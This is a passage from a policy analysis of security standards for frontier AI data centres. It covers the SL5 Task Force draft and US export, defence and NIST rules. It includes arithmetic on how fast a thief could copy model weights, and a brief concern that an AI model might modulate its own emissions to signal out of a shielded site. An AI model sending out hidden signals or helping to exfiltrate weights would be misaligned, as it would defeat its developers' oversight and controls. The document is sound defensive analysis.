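Standards bodies have begun to fill some of these gaps. The European body ETSI published a specification for AI computing platforms that covers secure start-up, isolation between users who share a GPU, and recovery of interrupted training, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). None of the specification's six groups of requirements covers buildings or staff vetting. Guo and Tomlinson also cover only the computing equipment and leave the building, its power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to a related project.

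### What the task force keeps from IL6 and ICD 705

The SL5 draft of March 2026 covers the whole site. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, as the foundation had recommended a month earlier. Thiergart and colleagues select 43 controls from ten families, with the most from communications protection (11) and the supply chain (nine). All but one were already in SP 800-53, and the exception, an inventory of suppliers, comes from NIST's guidance on supply chains. They add guidance under each control and fill in some of the values that the catalogue leaves blank. For instance, one control requires an organisation to authenticate devices before they connect but lets it decide which ones, and the draft specifies the AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) that handle protected models.

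This version of the SL5 draft has 43 controls, compared with 409 in FedRAMP High and 262 in RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026). It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, whereas RAND expects a company to put its SL3 controls in place within six to 12 months. A company would also need IL6 as a foundation, along with most of the controls from other high-security baselines.

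Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft mainly for an AI company close to automating its own research. They expect the value of such a company's best models to come increasingly from internal research rather than from serving customers. The SL5 network therefore has no connection to outside networks and no publicly accessible part. This would avoid the problem of the second copy as long as the company kept the model to itself.

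The buildings follow ICD 705. The company works inside "Red Zones", which have continuous walls, alarms, TEMPEST measures and the same guard response times as a SCIF. Staff may not have wireless devices, cameras or microphones there. How much of ICD 705 applies depends on whether the company worries only about theft of weights and encryption keys or also about sabotage and theft of research ideas.

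Some SL5 rules are stricter than those for a SCIF. Every entrance needs a vestibule with interlocking doors, so that nobody can follow an authorised person inside. SL5 also requires protected conduit for cables carrying any traffic from the machines that hold weights, even if it is encrypted, whereas a SCIF needs it only for cables carrying unencrypted traffic.

### What it replaces

A private company that adopts these rules cannot appoint a government official to enforce them, so under the draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the building. The draft also replaces classified information with "SL5-protected information" and clearances with five private sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5.

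Employees at every level fill in a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire, which the company checks against sources it can lawfully use. At the two highest levels, it also interviews the employee and their references. It repeats the checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Employees at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts, those at SenL-4 must also give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 accept restrictions on later jobs.

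Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 "custodian", must approve any operation on the weights. The two-person rule partly makes up for the weakness of private vetting, because a spy agency with one agent at the site would need to place or recruit another.

Every place from which staff can use the SL5 network must be in a Red Zone, including offices in cities such as San Francisco. Taken literally, the entry rule would require all researchers in those offices to have SenL-5 vetting or a constant escort, although Thiergart and colleagues describe SenL-5 as the level for the custodians of the weights. A later version will presumably need separate entry rules for offices and data halls.

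The draft also replaces government encryption equipment. Government agencies and their contractors can use devices certified by the National Security Agency to protect links between sites. Other companies generally can't, so Thiergart and colleagues require two commercial devices from different manufacturers, connected in series. An attacker who found a flaw in one would still have to break the other. This requirement is borrowed from the agency's "Rule of Two" for protecting classified data with commercial products.

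### What it adds for AI

The main addition is the Weight Enclave, an isolated part of the SL5 network that contains the protected models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. Each enclave is in a single facility. An experiment would go roughly like this:

1. A researcher, or an AI model doing research, writes code in the wider SL5 network and tries it there on less sensitive models.
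2. If the experiment needs the protected weights, the company tests the finished code and adds a cryptographic signature.
3. The accelerators in the enclave check the signature and refuse to run unsigned code.
4. They decrypt the weights and work on them in memory that the rest of the server cannot read.
5. The results leave over a link with a physical limit on its speed.

The fourth step calls for chips that companies may not be able to buy yet. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control access to its own memory, so that even a server administrator cannot override it. The accelerator should also encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators, accept only firmware signed by its manufacturer, and resist physical tampering.

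NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs fall short of this, according to Thiergart and colleagues, because their memory isolation depends on a protected area of the server's main processor. They also point out that the makers of commercial chips do not claim their chips resist physical attacks. A company that wants these features has to persuade the manufacturer to include them years in advance, while engineers are still designing the chip. The draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

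Signatures also leave a loophole, because an attacker who controls the server might run approved operations in an unintended order that sends out the weights. The firmware could check the order of operations, or the company could merge many small operations into a few larger ones and verify those. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether either method would be practical for training and research.

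Proving a chip's identity has limits too. The security company OPAQUE has released a standard under which a developer's key system gives a server the key to a model only after the server proves that its hardware and software meet agreed conditions. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that OPAQUE tried this on an NVIDIA H100, but that the 91 public tests use synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. A valid signature also doesn't show whether an attacker has extracted the chip's signing key, so the SL5 draft needs tamper protection as well as signatures.

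The racks that process protected models need their own shielding, inside a building that is already shielded. The draft specifies a reduction of 100 decibels, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. In open air, a receiver that could pick up the signal from 10 kilometres away would then have to be within about 10 centimetres. Thiergart and colleagues worry about both spies and an AI model that might vary its own emissions to send a message. But every pipe and cable has to pass through the shield without letting signals out, and technicians would have to open it for repairs. The hypothetical hall would have 560 such racks, each drawing about 180 kilowatts. The draft leaves open whether a weaker shield would be enough.

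Finally, the company must hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for content designed to corrupt a model. People then review what the screening software flags. If a training set contained 15 trillion tokens and the software flagged one in 10,000, reviewers would have 1.5 billion tokens to read. At 250 words a minute, that would take one person more than 40 working years, so the company would probably review only a sample, which the standard allows. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no available screening method is reliable against sophisticated attackers.

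### The limit on outbound data

RAND's SL4 benchmark already includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the weight store. The SL5 draft applies such a limit to the enclave's whole boundary. This limit is probably the draft's best answer to the difficulty of inspecting traffic, because it slows theft even when nobody notices it.

If a model takes up *S* bytes and the link carries *r* bits a second, copying the model takes *t* seconds, where

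*t* = 8*S* / *r*.

Copying a trillion-weight model of 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, out of a data center would take 160 seconds at 100 Gbit/s. At 10 Mbit/s, which is slower than most home broadband, it would take about 18.5 days.

| Link speed | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy a version compressed to a quarter of the size | Text the link could carry, in tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
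| 100 Gbit/s | 160 seconds | 40 seconds | 3.1 billion |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 31 million |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 310,000 |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days | 31,000 |

The token figures assume four bytes of text per token. The limit works because a model is very large and its answers are short. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a company would need other controls if that were not the case. They leave each company to choose a speed based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

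At 10 Mbit/s, 6,000 AI agents could each send out 50 tokens a second. A company automating its research might want far more agents. As the draft suggests, it could discard their intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and send out only the conclusions. If reasoning made up nine-tenths of the output, the same link could serve 60,000 agents.

A thief could also shorten the times in the table by compressing the model before copying it. Developers often compress models to about a quarter of their size with a modest loss of quality. If three enclaves held the same model, a thief inside all of them could copy a third of it from each. But the thief has to share the link with legitimate traffic. A thief who risked using only a tenth of a 10 Mbit/s link would need 185 days to copy the uncompressed model, and the developer might have a better model by then.

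The limit must be a physical property of the equipment, since an intruder could change a software setting. It doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, so the searches at the door and the two-person rule matter just as much.

Other secrets are much smaller than the weights. A 100-kilobyte file describing a new training method would cross a 10 Mbit/s link in less than a tenth of a second. RAND's report on research know-how found that such knowledge is also far harder to contain, because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The model's answers are valuable too, because a rival could train an imitation on them. At full speed, the same link could carry about 27 billion tokens of answers a day.

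### Training spread over several sites

The limit makes it very hard to train one model at several sites. Suppose two enclaves each hold a copy of the 2-terabyte model and train it on different data. To keep the copies the same, the sites have to exchange gradients, the proposed changes to the weights, after each step. Uncompressed gradients take up about as much space as the weights. If a step took 20 seconds, each site would have to send 800 Gbit/s, which is 80,000 times the 10 Mbit/s limit. Under the limit, a single exchange would take 18.5 days.

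Thiergart and colleagues forbid direct network connections between enclaves and require anything too large for the capped link to travel on encrypted drives. They speculate that several sites could train under these rules by doing reinforcement learning and exchanging gradients by courier once a day. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, so each site can spend much of its time generating attempts without data from the others. But at 20 seconds a step, the sites' copies of the model would diverge for more than 4,000 steps between deliveries. Researchers have trained smaller models with exchanges only every few hundred steps, so this plan would go well beyond those results.

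A company might instead ask for an exception for a fast, encrypted link between its own sites. Thiergart and colleagues list the security of long-distance links as one of their three main open questions, because they are not sure that even several encryption devices in a row would stop a capable state. Encryption also wouldn't stop an intruder who already controls a machine in the enclave, which is the purpose of the speed limit. It only protects the data from someone who taps the cable. A link fast enough for gradients could carry the whole model to the other site in 20 seconds, giving the intruder two sites to steal it from.

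So a company following the draft would probably have to fit its largest runs into one facility. This would favour developers with very large single sites.

### Whether a company can accredit itself

Thiergart and colleagues ask, without answering, whether self-certification gives "meaningful security assurance compared to government accreditation." The case against self-certification is strong. The security chief works for a company that loses money every day the hall stays closed, and would have to explain any refusal to sign to the chief executive. A government accrediting official does not work for the company, sees classified threat assessments, and can close a SCIF against the occupants' wishes.

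The company also decides which models are capable enough to need SL5 protection, so it could avoid the most expensive rules by setting a high threshold.

Government approval is not fully independent either. FedRAMP authorised GCC High largely because so many agencies were already using it. A company's security chief also has some advantages over a government official. A chief who has run GPU clusters may understand the risks of a firmware update better than an inspector who mostly sees offices. The chief can also approve changes quickly and go beyond ICD 705 without a waiver. Most importantly, a developer without a classified contract can't get government accreditation at present, so private accreditation is the only kind available to it.

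When a developer rents a hall from a cloud company, the draft's rule could be read as letting either company's security chief accredit it. The developer would lose more from a theft and the cloud company more from a delay, so a sensible developer would insist on doing the accreditation itself, with a contractual right to withhold its weights until it was satisfied.

An outside assessor would help, but the company would presumably choose and pay it, as under FedRAMP. Attacks on the finished site by a government team, like those Nevo proposes, would be better evidence of security than anyone's formal approval. They would directly test the private guards, vetting and enclaves, and would not require the site to have a classified contract. But government agencies would have to agree to carry them out.

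### Whether private vetting is enough

Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure about their substitute for clearances. They call it the strongest version that a private company can feasibly run, but say companies may need government help against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. A private employer has no access to intelligence files, and state privacy laws may limit how closely it can monitor staff, particularly in California, where many AI developers are based. The draft leaves open how to vet foreign citizens to an equivalent standard.

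The government could help through classified contracts, information sharing or a new law, and it has shown some willingness to do so. Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. The memorandum listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of help. Checking applicants' names against intelligence files would close the largest gap in the private system, even if the government gave the company only a yes or no.

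Such help could come with conditions. Just Security also cites a report that administration officials considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from using frontier models, until the industry objected. A developer that relied on the government to vet its staff would be more exposed to such a rule, and could lose researchers it had trusted for years.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes an economic case for government involvement. It argues that developers and data-centre operators are ill-equipped to resist sophisticated adversaries, and that this is a market failure because the public has an interest in keeping powerful models from being stolen. If so, even a well-intentioned company will tend to spend less on vetting than would be best for the country. This supports paying for security or requiring it, but does not show that government vetting, which Snowden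 and Teixeira both passed, catches most spies.

### The cost in money and research speed

Most outside criticism has been about strict AI security in general rather than the SL5 draft specifically. RAND, in a study of how the government might promote better security, warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, keep small firms out and harm American competitiveness. It also doubts that voluntary commitments are enough, because companies face pressure to move quickly.

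Shielded equipment could easily cost less than the work lost to the security rules. If each shielded rack cost an extra $100,000, which is only an assumption, 560 of them would add $56 million, less than 5 per cent of the $1.2 billion for the hall's GPUs. If the rules kept the cluster idle a tenth of the time, the operator would lose about $88 million a year, nearly four times the estimated staff bill.

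Researchers would notice the ban on interactive coding most. At present, they can debug by trying a change, looking at the result and trying another. If finding a fault takes 20 attempts at ten minutes each, the work takes an afternoon. If the code had to be tested and signed before each attempt, and that took four hours, it would add 80 hours, or two working weeks.

The task force replies that most experiments would not need the enclave. The wider SL5 network allows fast prototyping with code that has not been through full human review, as long as risky programs run in confined machines. This is a good answer for experiments on small models, but some faults appear only at full scale. It also doesn't help interpretability researchers, who need direct access to the weights to study a model's internal workings. Much of their work aims to make models safer, so the draft would slow some safety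 research more than it would slow ordinary research.

Running a finished model under such rules is easier than training one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that companies could build very secure inference sites now with proven technology. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that limited connections, fixed software and restricted entry make them unsuitable for many other uses. Fixed software is tolerable for a finished model, but a training team that rewrites its code every day could not work under that restriction.

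The task force also responds to worries about cost by pointing out that nobody has to operate at SL5 yet. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the aim is for developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. A developer could construct a suitable building and order suitable chips now, then leave the slow procedures until its models justified them. This would postpone most of the lost research time. But the developer would still have to pay for the shielding, land and chip features years ahead. A spy could also get hired or tamper with firmware before the stricter procedures began, so the developer would have to re-examine its staff and equipment before trusting the site with a more valuable model.

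An overlay starts from a list of controls, and a company can satisfy every item without asking whether a different design would need fewer of them. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) applies a method from safety engineering to an AI data centre under attack by a state. The method begins with the losses the owner cannot accept, then weighs design choices such as how many people work on the site, what equipment moves in and out, and what the systems connect to. For example, a hall designed to run for months without repairs would need few technicians, and so few escorts and searches. A developer could design the site this way and then check the result against the SL5 draft.

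The draft's benefits and drawbacks remain largely untested. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says that Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier AI developers. The mock-ups could show how long it takes to sign a piece of code, how many tokens a research team needs to send out of an enclave, and how much work the researchers lose.

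## Government rules that would ask accreditation of commercial AI data centres

No company has to follow the SL5 draft, but since 2024 the United States government has tried several times to apply its own security standards to AI developers and the companies that host their models. The strictest attempt was a set of export rules from January 2025, with controls based on FedRAMP High and limits on how fast weights could leave a site. Before those conditions took effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would drop the rules.

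The table shows how the main measures would treat a neocloud that trains a commercial model in the United States and has no government customer.

| Measure | What it calls for | Status | Would it bind this neocloud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export rules, January 2025 | Controls based on FedRAMP High, staff vetting, limits on the output of weights | Still in the regulations in August 2026, but Commerce said it would not enforce them | No, unless it wanted approval to build abroad |
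| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Technical standards for high-security AI data centres | A recommendation to agencies | No |
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | A security framework for AI that the Defense Department buys | Law; the department has to write the framework | No, unless it worked on such a model |
| NIST's overlays | Guidance on SP 800-53 controls for AI systems | One outline, from January 2026 | No; they are voluntary |

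### The export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, requires licences to send advanced AI chips to many countries. In October 2024 it began allowing operators of data centres in most of those countries to become "validated end users" if they passed a review, so that they could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

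The rule, printed in Federal Register (2024), required applicants to describe their guards, entry rules, network, suppliers and staff security, and to list their customers. The operator's own government had to give assurances about how the technology would be used. Officials from several departments would then set conditions for each operator and could inspect its sites. Operators had to report twice a year on their chips and on what customers did with them.

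The BIS regulation asked only for a "cybersecurity plan" and did not require FedRAMP or any other baseline, though BIS mentioned compliance with "relevant NIST standards" in its explanation of the rule. Officials could therefore decide how strict to be with each applicant, but a company could not know in advance what kind of building would pass.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was much more specific. It extended the licence requirement for chips to every country and also applied it to the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. A company based in the United States or a close ally could apply for "universal" status. A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, describes this status as a single authorisation to build data centres around the world, except in Macau and a group of restricted countries that includes China. To keep the status, the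 company had to follow an annex called Supplement No. 10.

The BIS annex requires compliance with SP 800-53 "consistent with the security requirements associated with FedRAMP High", plus nine numbered controls. These include round-the-clock guards at the entrances, test break-ins at the building, and a security operations centre. Some of the nine add little to FedRAMP High. The one on contractors' staff is already in it, and another lets staff run any software that is not on a banned list, whereas FedRAMP High allows only approved software. None of the nine requires two people to approve copying the weights, or addresses stray signals or hidden channels, and FedRAMP High doesn't cover these either.

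BIS required operators to give advanced model weights, and secret techniques for advanced training, the highest rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Each year, an assessor recognised by FedRAMP had to attest that the operator met the SP 800-53 requirements. The assessor had to have already taken a cloud provider through FedRAMP High. The annex doesn't mention a sponsoring agency, because BIS and other departments would decide on the company's status themselves. A neocloud could therefore have had an assessment close to FedRAMP High without first finding an agency that wanted its GPUs, which it must now do for Class D.

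The other conditions covered most of what a secure site needs, though often less strictly than the rules for classified regions:

- **Building.** Server areas could have no windows. The site needed either a roving patrol at all hours or perimeter sensors with a 15-minute response. Three sections of the Defense Department's building criteria for SCIFs applied, but not the whole document.
- **Staff.** The operator had to check anyone with unescorted access against sanctions lists and exclude people who had worked for the government, army or intelligence service of a restricted country. People who had worked for companies based there needed further vetting. Nobody needed a clearance or American citizenship.
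- **Ownership.** Officials would assess foreign influence using the same regulation that they use for facility clearances, but the company did not need a classified contract.
- **Equipment.** The operator had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in restricted countries, keep a chain of custody for chips in transit, and report theft or tampering within 30 days.

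A single-tenant training hall would have easily met the rule that weights must sit on devices no other organisation uses, but the limits on output would have been harder to meet. BIS required the operator to examine every interface through which someone could reach the weights, directly or indirectly, work out the output rate each one needed for its legitimate purpose, and prevent it from exceeding that rate. If a thief could extract the weights at the permitted rate within six months, the interface had to be narrow and well defined, such as one that only answers users' questions.

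Copying a 2-terabyte model at 1 Mbit/s takes about six months, so 1 Mbit/s would be the threshold for a model of this size. That rate can serve roughly 600 users at 50 tokens a second each, so any busy commercial service would exceed it and need the narrow interface. In a training cluster, the storage system has to send weights to the GPUs many thousands of times faster than that. BIS gave inference and fine-tuning as examples of narrow interfaces but did not explain what one would look like for training. It also did not say whether the limits had to be in hardware, as the SL5 draft requires.

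These conditions are closer to RAND's benchmarks for SL4 than to those for SL5. They include FedRAMP High controls and some limit on output, but not the isolated network or eight independent layers that RAND calls for at SL5.

A neocloud that trained models only in the United States could have ignored these rules, because it would have had no chips or weights to export. If it had sought universal validated end user (VEU) status to build in the Gulf, for example, its American data centres might also have had to comply, because BIS wrote this condition for "the VEU's datacenters" without limiting it to those abroad.

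### What happened after May 2025

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. Companies would have had to comply with most of it two days later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a law firm's summary, reported that BIS would tell its officials not to enforce the framework in the meantime and would issue a replacement "in the future". The conditions on baseline security, AI-specific security and staff vetting were not due to take effect until 15 January 2026, so no operator ever had to meet them under threat of enforcement.

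Despite the announcement, CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, an unofficial copy of the regulations checked on 26 August 2026, still contains the whole annex. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to decide whether the press release counted as a rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how much compliance risk to take. Under these conditions, a neocloud planning a foreign site would probably not build to the annex, though it might keep a list of what it would have to change to meet it.

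BIS has since used much vaguer wording. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. One condition is that the recipient has "demonstrated sufficient security procedures". The rule also requires independent testing in the United States, but this verifies the chip's performance, not the security of the site.

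### The AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST work with industry to create technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Under the plan, the sites should be able to resist the most determined and capable states, which is close to RAND's description of SL5. But the recommendation is in a passage on data centres for military and intelligence use. Elsewhere, the plan calls on agencies to help American developers protect their work from hackers and insiders, without setting a standard for the data centres where they train their models.

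The plan does not bind any company. If the agencies published a standard written for government sites, it could still help a neocloud, as SP 800-53 has helped the SL5 Task Force. They might not publish it, because a document that describes how to stop the most capable states would also help those states plan an attack.

The government's publications since then have been narrower. Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST, for instance, covers only the computing equipment. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order On Advanced AI Innovation And Security* describes as building on the Action Plan. One of the order's stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but its instructions concern government networks,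 software flaws, early government access to powerful models, and crime. It does not mention standards for data centres, and no finished public standard of the kind the Action Plan recommended seems to have appeared by November 2026.

### The defence authorisation act

Congress went further for AI that the military acquires. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of that AI, including model weights. The framework must cover risks from insiders and the supply chain, tampering and theft, and require stronger protection where theft would do more harm. It should draw on existing NIST publications as far as possible.

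The act also requires the department to take into account that the most capable AI systems may attract the most capable hackers, such as the intelligence and defence agencies of "peer and near-peer" nations. This is unusual, because the government's rules mostly rank the data and don't describe the attacker. The department had 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to update Congress on its progress.

The framework would apply to companies through their contracts with the department, so it would not cover the neocloud in the table. This is less clear if the neocloud's tenant sells the same model to the military, because a spy could steal either copy. If the department required protection for every copy of the weights it buys, the neocloud would have to comply to keep its tenant. If the department protected only its own copy, the framework would do little to keep the model from a foreign state.

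Civilian agencies' rules may also bind companies that have no direct contract with them. In June 2026, GSA proposed a contract clause for cases where a large language model processes government data. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, write that the clause's duties would pass down the whole supply chain, including to developers and operators that had not signed the main contract. These duties include reporting incidents and keeping people from viewing the data. A neocloud might therefore be bound because a customer's customer works for an agency. But the clause covers government data processed by a finished model, so it would probably not apply to a cluster that only trains the model.

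### NIST's overlays

NIST, whose catalogue underlies nearly all of these rules, is writing its own overlays for AI. It started the project in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. On 20 October 2026 it replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the name because an executive order, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence". NIST left the contents and its earlier documents unchanged.

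NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five intended uses. Four cover organisations that use generative models, predictive models, single agents or groups of agents. Only the fifth, "Security Controls for SI Developers", could apply to a training cluster, and NIST names model weights among the components the overlays will address.

That volume is still some way off. The January outline in NIST (2026) covers predictive AI, such as forecasting when machinery will fail and screening job applicants. NIST planned to publish full drafts of the predictive AI volume and an introduction by the end of June 2026, but its project page, updated in October, lists nothing newer than the outline. NIST aims to finish the whole series in 2027, if it has the resources.

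The outline treats "Prevent Exfiltration", the control against sending data out without permission, as relevant to AI. But it assumes that an organisation starts from the moderate baseline, which is a level below the baseline used for FedRAMP High, and the only physical controls it proposes to add concern voltage and environmental alarms. This is reasonable for a company that screens job applicants, and NIST says it may revisit the choice of baseline. If the developers' volume kept the same starting point, it would be a weak guide for a site that a state wants to steal from.

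In a public presentation, *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) said that the controls for AI would be largely similar to those for other software. This is a fair claim about most of a cluster's servers, but it is less true of GPU networks, checkpoints and firmware, where the Foundation for American Innovation found the largest gaps.

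NIST leaves each organisation to apply the overlays as needed, so the neocloud could ignore them. They could still become binding if an agency wrote them into contracts or Congress referred to them in a law. Pillitteri and Vassilev also note that anyone may write an overlay, as the SL5 Task Force has done, so a developer does not have to wait for NIST to write one.

### Whether to make security mandatory

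The best argument for a mandatory standard is that security puts a company at a disadvantage when its rivals don't adopt it. An operator that halts its cluster to follow strict rules loses income while its competitors keep training. A law that covered every American frontier developer and its data centre landlords would remove most of that disadvantage within the United States. It would also create demand for accreditation among neoclouds, whose private customers have not required FedRAMP.

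The timing of the rules also matters because many protections are hard to add once a company has built a hall or signed a lease. CoreWeave alone would have to add more than 1.4 GW a year to reach its 2030 goal, so each year the government waited, more capacity could be built without those protections.

The export rules also show that a mandatory scheme does not have to depend on classified contracts or agency sponsors. Commerce could enforce those rules simply by withdrawing a company's access to chips abroad. It has no similar power over a neocloud that buys chips in the United States for its own American sites, so Congress would probably have to create that power.

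However, officials do not yet have a good standard to impose. FedRAMP High is ready and has assessors, but a company could meet it in full and still be vulnerable to attack by a capable state. If the law required it, companies would have less reason to do more. The SL5 draft is more ambitious, but it depends partly on chips that may not exist and on procedures that nobody has tried at full scale. If Congress made the draft compulsory now, developers might spend years on measures that turn out not to work.

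A mandatory scheme would also need more reviewers than FedRAMP has had since its cuts. These reviewers would need to be able to refuse a site that customers already use, which FedRAMP did not manage to do with GCC High.

Unstable policy may be just as serious. Less than four months passed between the publication of the export framework in January 2025 and the announcement of its end, which is hardly enough time to plan a building, let alone construct one. An operator that had ordered equipment early to meet the framework's conditions would have gained no regulatory benefit, while a competitor that waited would have saved the money.

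The present administration also firmly opposes mandatory rules. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the signing of a voluntary AI order in May after pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, and that the president signed a nearly identical voluntary order in June. The June order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. This limits what agencies can do under that section. Congress could still pass a law on data centre security, but it would need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September the vice president again praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

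A narrow requirement seems more defensible than a full mandatory standard. Congress could cover only sites that hold the most capable models, and require a yearly independent assessment, a map of where the weights go, and a test attack by a government team. These duties would produce evidence about whether a site is secure without fixing its design in law. The June order provides a possible threshold, since it has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". That designation is currently based on a model's cyber capabilities, and developers choose whether to submit their models for it. A security law would have to make submission compulsory and apply during training, because a thief can copy a checkpoint months before the model is finished.
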